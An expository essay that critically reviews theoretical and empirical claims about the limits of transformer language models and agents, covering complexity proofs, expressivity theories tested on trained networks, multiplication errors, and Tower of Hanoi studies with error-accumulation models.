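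The largest problem of this kind on real roads, as of March 2025, is a walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars. It takes 178 days, and a team led by William Cook proved that no reordering would save even one second. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

The University of Waterloo account of that computation also gives the Sikkas some support. Keld Helsgaun, who writes software for finding good tours, found one only 0.09% longer than optimal within an hour of receiving the file, and found the optimal tour the next day. Proving it optimal took about two more months, and the whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time. Checking the tour was therefore much harder than finding it, but it was still possible because the software had to examine only 2,121 subproblems.

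Worst-case problems still exist. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong constructed traveling salesman problems with about 200 cities that take the solver Concorde several days, more than a million times longer than ordinary problems of the same size. A delivery company is unlikely to encounter one by chance. Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up on a problem and is now "a starting point to try other approaches". An agent with access to a solver can try those approaches as well as a person can, and its success depends mainly on whether it states the problem correctly.

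### What a token budget rules out

Sikka and Sikka anticipated the reply that reasoning models escape the limit because they write many tokens before answering. They disagreed, but called this an intuition and left the rigorous analysis for later. One of their two reasons is that each token still comes from an operation of limited complexity, and a single step of the task may need more. But a model can spread a long step over many tokens, so this argument again confuses producing a token with producing an answer.

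Their other reason, that developers allow far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks would need, is correct. They cite an Apple study of reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A model without tools that fills in the dynamic-programming table for 20 cities, writing one token per step, needs about 400 million tokens. With a budget of 100,000, it completes about one four-thousandth of the table. The same model with access to a computer can write a program of a few hundred tokens and run it to get the answer soon afterwards.

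The proof therefore establishes only that a model with a fixed number of tokens performs a fixed number of operations and cannot complete a task that requires more. Sikka and Sikka give a sound example, a prompt that tells the model to perform more operations than its whole response will involve. No computer with a time limit or person with a deadline could follow such an instruction. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen objects more generally to inferences of this kind because they ignore constant factors, additional resources and the large benefits that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

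A token budget gives no failure rate until someone measures how many tokens the tasks in use require.

The paper already contained much of what Vishal Sikka conceded to WIRED. It says it is about the limits of individual models, states that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and points to composite systems as a remedy, with Vianai's own website among the references. These statements are hard to reconcile with its claim that one agent cannot verify another's work.

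WIRED also cited an OpenAI paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which derives lower bounds on error rates. The paper doesn't support the Sikkas' argument, because its bounds come from training and don't depend on transformers or how much computation they use. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been through its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. Unlike an expressivity bound, this result accounts for how the facts are distributed, so it can yield an error rate. It does not apply to a model that has learned to say "I don't know", or to an agent that looks the date up.

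### A proof about learning human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (September 2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues also started from learning, but gave a much more careful proof and reached a more sweeping conclusion. They argued that no feasible method, present or future, can learn to behave even approximately like a human. They were disputing the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close.

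They imagine an engineer who can draw as many perfect examples as needed from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as n bits, with something a human might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) may be as small as 1 divided by a fixed power of n. With two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and situations of 1,000 bits, the engineer's program could pass by being right 50.0001% of the time. The learning method only has to produce such a program with non-negligible probability. The engineer may also assume that a suitable program exists and runs quickly, so any difficulty lies in finding it.

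The proof shows that a fast learning method for this task would also give a fast way to solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, you receive examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and are promised that either some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which is true. You could do this by running the learning method on the examples several times and testing the resulting programs on fresh examples. If one of them beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no short program could do so. If none does, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so no fast learning method exists unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Most theorists think they cannot, but nobody has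 proved it, so the result is conditional.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that their errors cannot be kept small. If that followed, it would be bad news for anyone who wants an agent to do a person's job.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the symbol D changes its meaning along the way. In the description of the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The difference is one of logical order:

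- Proved: for every fast learning method, there is some distribution on which it fails.
- Needed: on the distribution of human behaviour, every fast learning method fails.

Learning theorists have known since the 1980s that some functions, such as those built from cryptography, are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. The proved statement is close to this result, but the proof does not show that human behaviour is like those functions. Guerzhoy compares applying the result to human behaviour with calling a particular logic puzzle hard because such puzzles are NP-complete in general, when that puzzle may belong to an easy special case.

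Guerzhoy also shows that the proof must contain an error, because the same argument would rule out tasks that machines can learn. The proof doesn't depend on the examples coming from humans, so human behaviour could be replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done well since 2012. It would also imply that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is certainly learnable.

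Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Learning methods have built-in preferences for some patterns over others, and the repaired proof would then have to show that no such preference suits human behaviour. The most natural defence of the proof is that human intelligence is general. People can bring any belief to bear on any new problem, so the distribution of their behaviour may be nearly arbitrary. Guerzhoy answers that it looks highly structured, since a record of human chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. Another possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones. But they usually need pen and paper for that, and the learning problem may become much easier if the examples include what they write down.

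Another difficulty is that the theorem sets a very low bar, which current models clear when the situations are passages of text and the behaviour is the writer's next token. A model that picks the right one of 100,000 tokens only one time in ten beats chance by a factor of 10,000, and current models do much better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues expect this likeness to human behaviour to disappear under stricter tests. They may be right about particular tests, but that is an empirical claim about particular models, and the theorem is no substitute for testing it.

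In the reply, since published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, Guerzhoy does not claim to show that learning human behaviour is feasible. Guerzhoy goes a little further in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), arguing that if physical processes cannot feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then the appearance of humans on Earth was exponentially unlikely. A weakness of this argument is that "exponentially" describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and evolution had to succeed only once, at one size.

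In *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (September 2026), van Rooij again set out the concepts behind this line of argument, as a defence against exaggerated claims about AI. One of them is fixed-parameter tractability. A problem has this property if some method solves it in time f(k)·n^α, where n is the size of the input, α is a constant and k measures some other feature of the input. The time may grow very quickly with k, but for any fixed k it grows only polynomially with n. With f(k) = 2^k, α = 1, k = 10 and n = 1,000, the method takes about a million steps, whereas 2^1000 steps would be infeasible. Many NP-hard problems are tractable in this sense. A proof that human behaviour is infeasible to learn would therefore also have to show that no such feature of it stays small.

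## Parity, counting and lookup: seven theories tested on trained models

People often use expressivity theorems to guess what trained networks will get wrong. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested such guesses for seven theories of what a transformer can do in a single forward pass, by writing down the predictions, training some transformers and counting the matches. The best theory did well on small networks trained for one task. On pretrained language models, all seven did worse than a rule that always predicts failure.

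### The theories and the tasks

Three of the theories (Star-free, AC0 and BAPO) assume hard attention, so a head in them cannot average over many positions. Each theory has its own test of whether a task is easy:

- **Star-free:** Hard attention looks only backwards. The easy tasks are patterns that depend on the order of events but not on counts that go round in a cycle, such as odd and even.
- **AC0:** Hard attention looks in both directions. A task is easy if constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve it.
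- **TC0:** Attention can average, so the circuits also have majority gates.
- **C-RASP:** A task is easy if a program in this counting language solves it. Such programs cannot pick out one position by matching its content to a query.
- **MPC (massively parallel computation):** Positions are like machines that exchange messages. Each has much less memory than the whole input needs, but unlimited computing power. A task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough.
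- **BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle):** Wherever one cuts the input in two, the second part may receive only a few summary bits and a few tokens from the first. A task is easy if the same small allowance works at every length.
- **Sensitivity:** This is the only theory about learning. A task is hard if the number of input bits that would each change the answer when flipped grows, on average, in proportion to the input's length.

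The 19 tasks include deciding whether most bits in a string are 1, fetching the item at a given position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in a network. Altabaa and colleagues proved new results where it was not yet known whether a task was easy under a theory.

They ran three experiments. In the first, they trained each four-layer transformer on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested it on new inputs of that size. In the second, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and method of marking positions. In the third, they gave the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, at sizes up to 128.

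To compare tasks with different odds of a lucky guess, they rescaled accuracy as

(a − b) / (1 − b)

where a is the share of correct answers and b is the share that the best constant answer would get right. A task counts as easy if this score reaches 90% at the largest size. For a yes-or-no question with b = 1/2, that means 95% correct answers. "Hard" therefore covers everything from coin-tossing to 94% correct, which makes it a much coarser measure than a failure rate. The grading is also lenient in one respect: a single successful training run, or a single successful language model, is enough for "easy".

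### The scores

| Theory | Tasks predicted easy | Matches at trained lengths | Matches on longer inputs | Matches on pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 7 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 8 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
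| MPC | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 0 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The last row is calculated from the task-by-task results of Altabaa and colleagues, who do not report it. The pretrained models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, so always answering "hard" would have produced more matches than any of the seven theories. The two theories with the most matches for these models are also the two most pessimistic. At trained lengths, C-RASP does better than the constant answer, with 16 matches against 11. But with only 19 tasks, several of them closely related, a difference of one or two matches means little.

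TC0's low score is partly a result of how the test treats it. The theorem only rules tasks out, but the test counts every remaining task as a predicted success, which nobody has proved. Under a strict reading, TC0 predicts only that transformers cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a network, either with one-way links or with two-way links. Both predictions depend on unproved conjectures, and both came true in all three experiments. However, the small models already failed at these tasks with eight points, and the theoretical limit doesn't apply at a fixed size because it concerns networks of unbounded size.

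### Parity is hard to learn

The results on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, seem to support the stricter theories. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all predict that parity is hard, and the small transformers failed at it.

But the networks failed even on the examples they had trained on. With strings of 8 bits and 65,536 training examples, five networks got between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of those examples right. Only 256 such strings exist, so each appeared about 256 times in training. A network of this size has roughly three million weights, more than enough to store 256 answers. Some setting of the weights would therefore have worked, and training must have failed to find it. The three expressivity theories correctly predicted failure but misidentified its cause.

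Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed a better explanation in 2024, the basis of the Sensitivity theory. Flipping any bit in a 256-bit string changes its parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of 256. For the majority question, the average is only about 13, because a single bit matters only when the counts of 0s and 1s are nearly tied. Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, small changes to its weights ruin the answer. The wenights that work are therefore isolated points, which training can easily miss. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that this explanation is closest to the real mechanism, though they did not test it directly.

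A related task is graded as easy, but networks rarely learned it on long strings. They had to learn the parity of two or three bits at fixed positions that the training data never identified. For strings of 64 bits or more, at most one of 25 training runs succeeded at each length.

### Counting and lookup

Theories that assume hard attention wrongly predict that transformers will fail at majority, the task of deciding which bit is more common in a string. In these theories, a head reads only one position, which isn't enough to find the majority, but a real attention head can average over the whole string. Small transformers trained on strings of up to 32 bits learned the task and still solved it at 256 bits.

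C-RASP has the opposite weakness, since it can count but cannot look things up. Altabaa and colleagues proved that for a family of lookup tasks with m-bit keys, a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2^m/m, whereas a single ordinary attention head needs a width proportional to m. For m = 20, the program size is more than 50,000, while the width is a small multiple of 20. Consistent with the proof, the small networks learned to fetch the item at a given position at every size, contrary to C-RASP's prediction.

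They had more trouble when one lookup depended on another. In the string

c a d b c a b c

the last symbol is c. The previous c is followed by a, and the a before that one is followed by d. One such hop gives the answer a, and two hops give d. Small networks learned one hop at every size, but they learned two hops only for strings of 8 symbols and never learned three. Every theory except C-RASP that applies to the task predicts that all three are easy.

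The small networks also failed to learn to check whether a list of links contains a particular one, until Altabaa and colleagues changed the training. They put the question before the list and labelled every link as a match or not, instead of labelling only the final answer. The same kind of network then learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. The original failure is therefore hard to explain by the architecture alone.

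The pretrained models had almost the reverse profile. They could check a list for a link, but at larger sizes they failed to take a majority or fetch an item by its position. Four-layer transformers do both well, so the transformer design cannot be the obstacle. Altabaa and colleagues point instead to tokenization, training data and the training recipe, which none of the seven theories describes.

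They also ran GPT-5, a model from August 2025, with reasoning switched on. It then solved most of the task settings up to size 128. There were three exceptions:

- **Brackets:** The model had to list every legal next symbol after each bracket, and one slip anywhere made the whole answer wrong. With 128 pairs of brackets there are 257 such lists, so even 99% accuracy on each, with independent errors, would give a fully correct answer only about 8% of the time. Altabaa and colleagues think this format probably caused the failures.
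- **Binary addition:** Between 3% and 25% of the answers, depending on the format, ran into the token limit and counted as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy at some middle sizes but changed no grades.
- **Combined lookup:** The model had to fetch three bits by position and report whether all of them were 1.

Agents normally run with reasoning on, so these results are closer to their situation than the main experiment is. The exceptions don't match what circuit theory predicts. They include binary addition, which is in AC0, the weakest of the circuit classes, but not path-finding, which probably lies outside TC0.

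### Composing two facts

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that a single attention layer cannot reliably do chained lookups once the lists it must search are long enough. In their example, the prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ends by asking what John's mother does for a living. This task is called function composition because the answer is f(g(x)), where x is John, g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession.

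A single layer computes its query from the word "John", before it has any information about who the mother is. From the list of professions, each attention head brings back d numbers and the sum of the attention weights. With H heads and p bits per number, that is H(d + 1)p bits. Because the mother could be anyone on the list, those bits must in effect contain the whole list. If there are n people and n possible professions, the list takes n log n bits, so the layer fails whenever

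H(d + 1)p < n log n

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048 bits, so the limit is about 5,300 people.

Unusually for this field, the theorem gives an error rate. If the layer falls R bits short, its probability of answering wrongly is at least R/(3n log n), averaged over random lists and questions. For 10,000 people and the layer above, this lower bound is about 17%. But the proof doesn't cover a second layer, which could look up the profession after the first has found the mother. Peng and colleagues acknowledged this and described complexity results of their kind as "mere warnings".

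In December 2024 there followed a theorem for deeper networks. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved without any conjecture that a text-generating transformer with L layers cannot perform a certain chain of L lookups, provided that

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. For a network with the dimensions above and only two layers, the condition holds when the prompt has at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with 1,234 digits. Each extra layer raises the exponent by a factor of 16. The theorem is a real advance, since earlier limits on multi-layer transformers all depended on conjectures, but it has no bearing on any prompt that could exist. One additional layer makes the same chain easy, and so do L steps of written reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* nevertheless presented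 these theorems as evidence of a hard limit on language models.

Trained models do have trouble combining facts without writing out intermediate steps, but the pattern of failures suggests that training is the cause. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew but failed to combine two invented facts, even though both tasks require the same number of lookups.

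In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built networks that pass the intermediate fact (the mother, in the example above) from one round of processing to the next, then varied only the training objective. When trained to predict only the answer, two of the three versions were almost perfect on questions whose intermediate fact had appeared in no two-step training example. When the networks were trained to predict every token, as language models are, accuracy on those questions rose and then declined, although the networks could still recall both facts.

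Models keep getting better at answering questions without written reasoning, though the single-pass theorems have not changed. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by how long the same questions take people. At 50% reliability, GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take people about three minutes, and the time for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

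### Long multiplication

Multiplication is the other standard example of a deceptively hard task. In early 2023, as Quanta Magazine reported, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples. It did very well on similar problems but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination missing from the training data.

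The depth limit doesn't explain these results, because integer multiplication is in TC0. Three years later, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reported quite different numbers for models that had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. After seeing ten solved examples, the open model Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of products of two four-digit numbers right. An agent with a calculator has little need to multiply unaided.

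Small models still make many mistakes, and the mistakes have a structure that no expressivity theory describes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models on 16,991 products of numbers with one to four digits. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Errors that small could be acceptable in a rough estimate but not in bookkeeping, so whether they count as failures depends on how the answer is used.

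The order of difficulty can also be the reverse of what theory suggests. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the first digit can depend on all of their digits. Yet the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which models got the first digit right and the last digit wrong.

Even for a fixed model and task, the failure rate depends on how many attempts the model gets. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the reasoning model R1-14B multiplied six-digit numbers written in base 7. It got 14% right on the first attempt and solved 84% within 32 attempts. Its failure rate is therefore 16% if it gets 32 attempts and something can check the answers, and 86% otherwise.

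### A bound that predicts numbers

One recent bound comes much closer to a usable prediction. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) counts the different texts a model can produce from prompts of a given length if it always picks the most likely next token.

Suppose the prompt consists of m vectors of d numbers each. No number is larger than r in size, and the model cannot distinguish numbers that lie within the same small interval of width ε. Each number then has at most about 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, so the number of distinguishable prompts, and therefore of outputs, is at most

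(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n texts of length n. Some of them must be out of reach once

n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

and beyond that point, the largest possible share of reachable texts shrinks by a factor of V with every extra token. For example, if d is 1,000, each number has 1,000 distinguishable values and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each prompt vector is good for at most 600 tokens of output.

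To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of small open models and searched for prompt vectors that would make the models reproduce a given text exactly. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length, then fell sharply. For Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, the length at which half the attempts failed grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of prompt vectors, as the bound predicts.

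The predicted lengths were too high by a factor of 7.8 to 20.4, depending on the model. Refining the bound to account for the region the vectors actually occupy and each token's frequency reduced this factor to between 4.6 and 10.8. The paper claims a factor of less than ten, which the refined bound achieves for five of the seven models.

The bound does much better than the others because it contains the network's actual dimensions and concerns the share of all texts, instead of the hardest text at some unspecified length. It still doesn't predict how often agents fail. Agents receive ordinary tokens, not vectors optimised for the purpose, and for ordinary tokens a simpler count gives a tighter limit. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^m prompts of m tokens, so a machine that always answers the same prompt in the same way can produce at most V^m texts. Short prompts therefore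 can't produce most long texts, but almost all of those texts are gibberish that nobody wants an agent to write.

Meyer and colleagues also proved a limit for prompts of any length, under a stronger assumption about precision. They connect it with an experiment in which models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly on longer ones. The connection is doubtful because, for vectors of 1,000 numbers, even at very coarse precision, their formula guarantees unreachable texts only beyond 10^200 tokens. More likely, the models' copying skill did not carry over from short strings to long ones. Samy Jelassi and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that even transformers trained to copy struggle as the strings get longer.

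## The Tower of Hanoi and long sequences of steps

Each step of copying a string is easy, yet models make mistakes when the string gets long. The best-known example of this kind of failure comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

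Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 disks have to move to the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move back on top of the largest disk. The shortest solution for n disks therefore contains the shortest solution for n − 1 disks twice, plus one move, for a total of 2^n − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

Choosing each move is easy. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered move, always one peg round in the same direction. Each even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A solver can also compute move m without knowing the earlier moves. The number of zeros at the end of m in binary determines the disk, and two remainders after division by 3 determine the pegs. TC0 circuits can compute all of this, so the depth limit on a single pass does not explain why a model would fail at the puzzle.

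### Apple's study and its critics

The Apple study that Sikka and Sikka cited, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), gave the Tower of Hanoi to several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It also used three other puzzles: Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of checkers), River Crossing (ferrying actors and their agents over a river, with rules about who may be together) and Blocks World (restacking blocks). The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator rejected any solution with an illegal move. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

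On the Tower of Hanoi, the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then wrote less near the point of collapse, even though most of their token budget was unused. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

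Critics objected that the models failed because they ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens. The prompt also told the models to include the full list of moves in their reasoning, and writing it both there and in the answer would exceed the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek. For eight disks, however, two copies take only about 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues dropped sizes above 12 disks from a revised version of their paper and pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255.

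*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggests that reasoning may also drop because the model abandons a task that looks too long to finish. The replication also split the puzzle into smaller parts so that the model never had to write the whole solution at once. The Decoder reported that this worked with up to seven disks but that performance collapsed at eight, so the length of a single answer can't be the whole explanation.

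Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of actors and agents, a three-person boat cannot get everyone across, so every answer counted as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and replied that models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at that size even though it almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. An expressivity bound cannot explain such a difference, because it holds regardless of the training data.

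The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves. In these preliminary tests, accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That is a fair objection to using the test to study reasoning, but an agent's failure rate depends on whether it completes the task, and an agent that can run code would use the program.

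*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, is sympathetic to the study but acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

### Small errors over many moves

A much simpler explanation is that models make occasional slips. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of its other moves. The probability of L correct moves in a row is then p^L.

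| Disks | Moves | 99.5% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

For an even chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error, the error rate per move, e, must satisfy (1 − e)^1,048,575 = 1/2. This gives e ≈ ln 2 / 1,048,575 ≈ 7 × 10^−7, or one error in about 1.5 million moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so halving the error rate allows only about one more disk at the same odds.

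A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse when a graph's horizontal axis shows disks instead of moves. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops. They took these as a sign of brittle pattern matching, reasoning that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually. But they also give the formula p^L for the Tower of Hanoi. By that formula, if a model follows the right algorithm but makes an error once in 200 moves, its success rate falls from 86% with five disks to under 1% with ten.

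Apple's data show that the assumption of independent errors is wrong, though. If the first error comes at about move 40 on average, a constant error rate would be about 2.5% per move, and a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better than that. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with 12. The error rate must therefore depend on the size of the puzzle as well as on the number of moves.

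*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when the text they are reading contains their own earlier ones, and that removing this history helps. This effect matters for tasks in which a model could otherwise recover from a mistake. It doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on the error rate when every earlier step was correct.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that p^L fits measured accuracy badly and proposed a different formula. In their account, attention picks up a little noise from irrelevant tokens, and the noise accumulates until a wrong token wins. If the noise has two independent directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

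1 − exp(−(c₀/c)²)

where c₀ is a constant for each model and task. With c₀ = 100, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were the same, the other two figures would be 80% and 40%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general form of this formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten disks, numbered the disks at random to rule out memorised solutions, and supplied the algorithm. Accuracy still fell as c increased, roughly as the formula predicts. They see this as evidence against both a collapse of reasoning and a limit on expressivity. The results are good evidence that errors accumulate, but weaker evidence that they start as noise in attention, because a version in which the noise grows more slowly fits about as well, and the formula failed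 completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt specified a method.

### A million moves without an error

If slips cause the collapse, correcting them should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) tested this with 20 disks. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning model, and got all 1,048,575 moves right.

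An ordinary program made a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contained the rule for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The program discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were wrong more often. It collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

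Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong replies agree with one another. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At p = 99.9%, a single reply per move has practically no chance of producing a million correct moves. A lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total number of replies grows in proportion to s log s.

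The run still took more than three million calls to produce a solution that a few lines of code can print. Meyerson and colleagues estimated costs in advance and chose a model that saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial ones.

They also assumed that someone already knew how to divide the task into steps and which rule to follow. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. One move took 18 votes because some replies made the same mistake of reading a peg's list of disks from the wrong end. These replies put disk 13 on a peg as if disk 14 were on top, but the top disk was disk 2. If most replies had made this mistake, voting would have settled on the wrong move, even with more votes.

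The success is still strong evidence that the collapse at eight disks does not come from a limit on what transformers can compute, because the model chose every move. The surrounding program only passed on positions, filtered replies and counted votes.

### A horizon of 19 to 31 steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* argues that the architecture does limit how long a model can keep track of an exact state. The paper covers twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In its main task, the model must rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps needed. GPT-4o solved 78% of the problems at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30.

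The "horizon", the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%, was between 19 and 31 for all twelve models. On problems deeper than 20, the models solved 17–42% unaided and 76–94% with an exact solver. With the solver, the remaining failures came from mistakes in passing information to and from it.

The paper models the decline with an error rate that rises at each step. For GPT-4o, the rate starts at about 2% and goes up by 0.1 percentage points per step. The probability of d steps without an error is then at most about

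exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

which reaches 50% at 22 steps. For 95% reliability the limit is only 2.4 steps. Although the paper presents the general formula as a theorem, it follows from the assumed error rates by simple arithmetic, and the numbers come from fitting it to measured accuracy. It does not derive them from the transformer's design.

The main evidence for an architectural cause is that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions improved its results on the deeper problems by only 0.9 percentage points. But this tested only one small model and one training set, so other training might still work. Larger models also had longer horizons, with 20 steps for the Llama model with 8 billion weights and 28 for the one with 70 billion. The paper relates this to the width of the network, but it has only four data points and notes that the total number of weights fits them at least as well.

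The paper's capacity bound suggests that an architectural limit does not cause the errors. The paper estimates that a single attention layer in a model like GPT-4o can distinguish about 2^18,425 states, whereas 16 items have only about 2^44 possible orders. It therefore attributes the errors to attention that becomes less focused as the text grows. However, the measured loss of focus accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate, and the paper leaves the formal link between the capacity bound and the error rate as an open problem.

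o3-mini has the longest horizon, 31 steps, ahead of the larger o3 at 29. The paper suggests that o3-mini probably uses a better reasoning strategy, but if strategy can extend the horizon, the architecture does not determine it. Models of the same general kind have also gone much further on other tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measured how many steps of a simple task a model can carry out in one answer, and found 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. These results make it unlikely that 19 to 31 steps is a general limit of transformers, though they don't refute the horizon for rearranging lists, because steps in different tasks are not equally hard.

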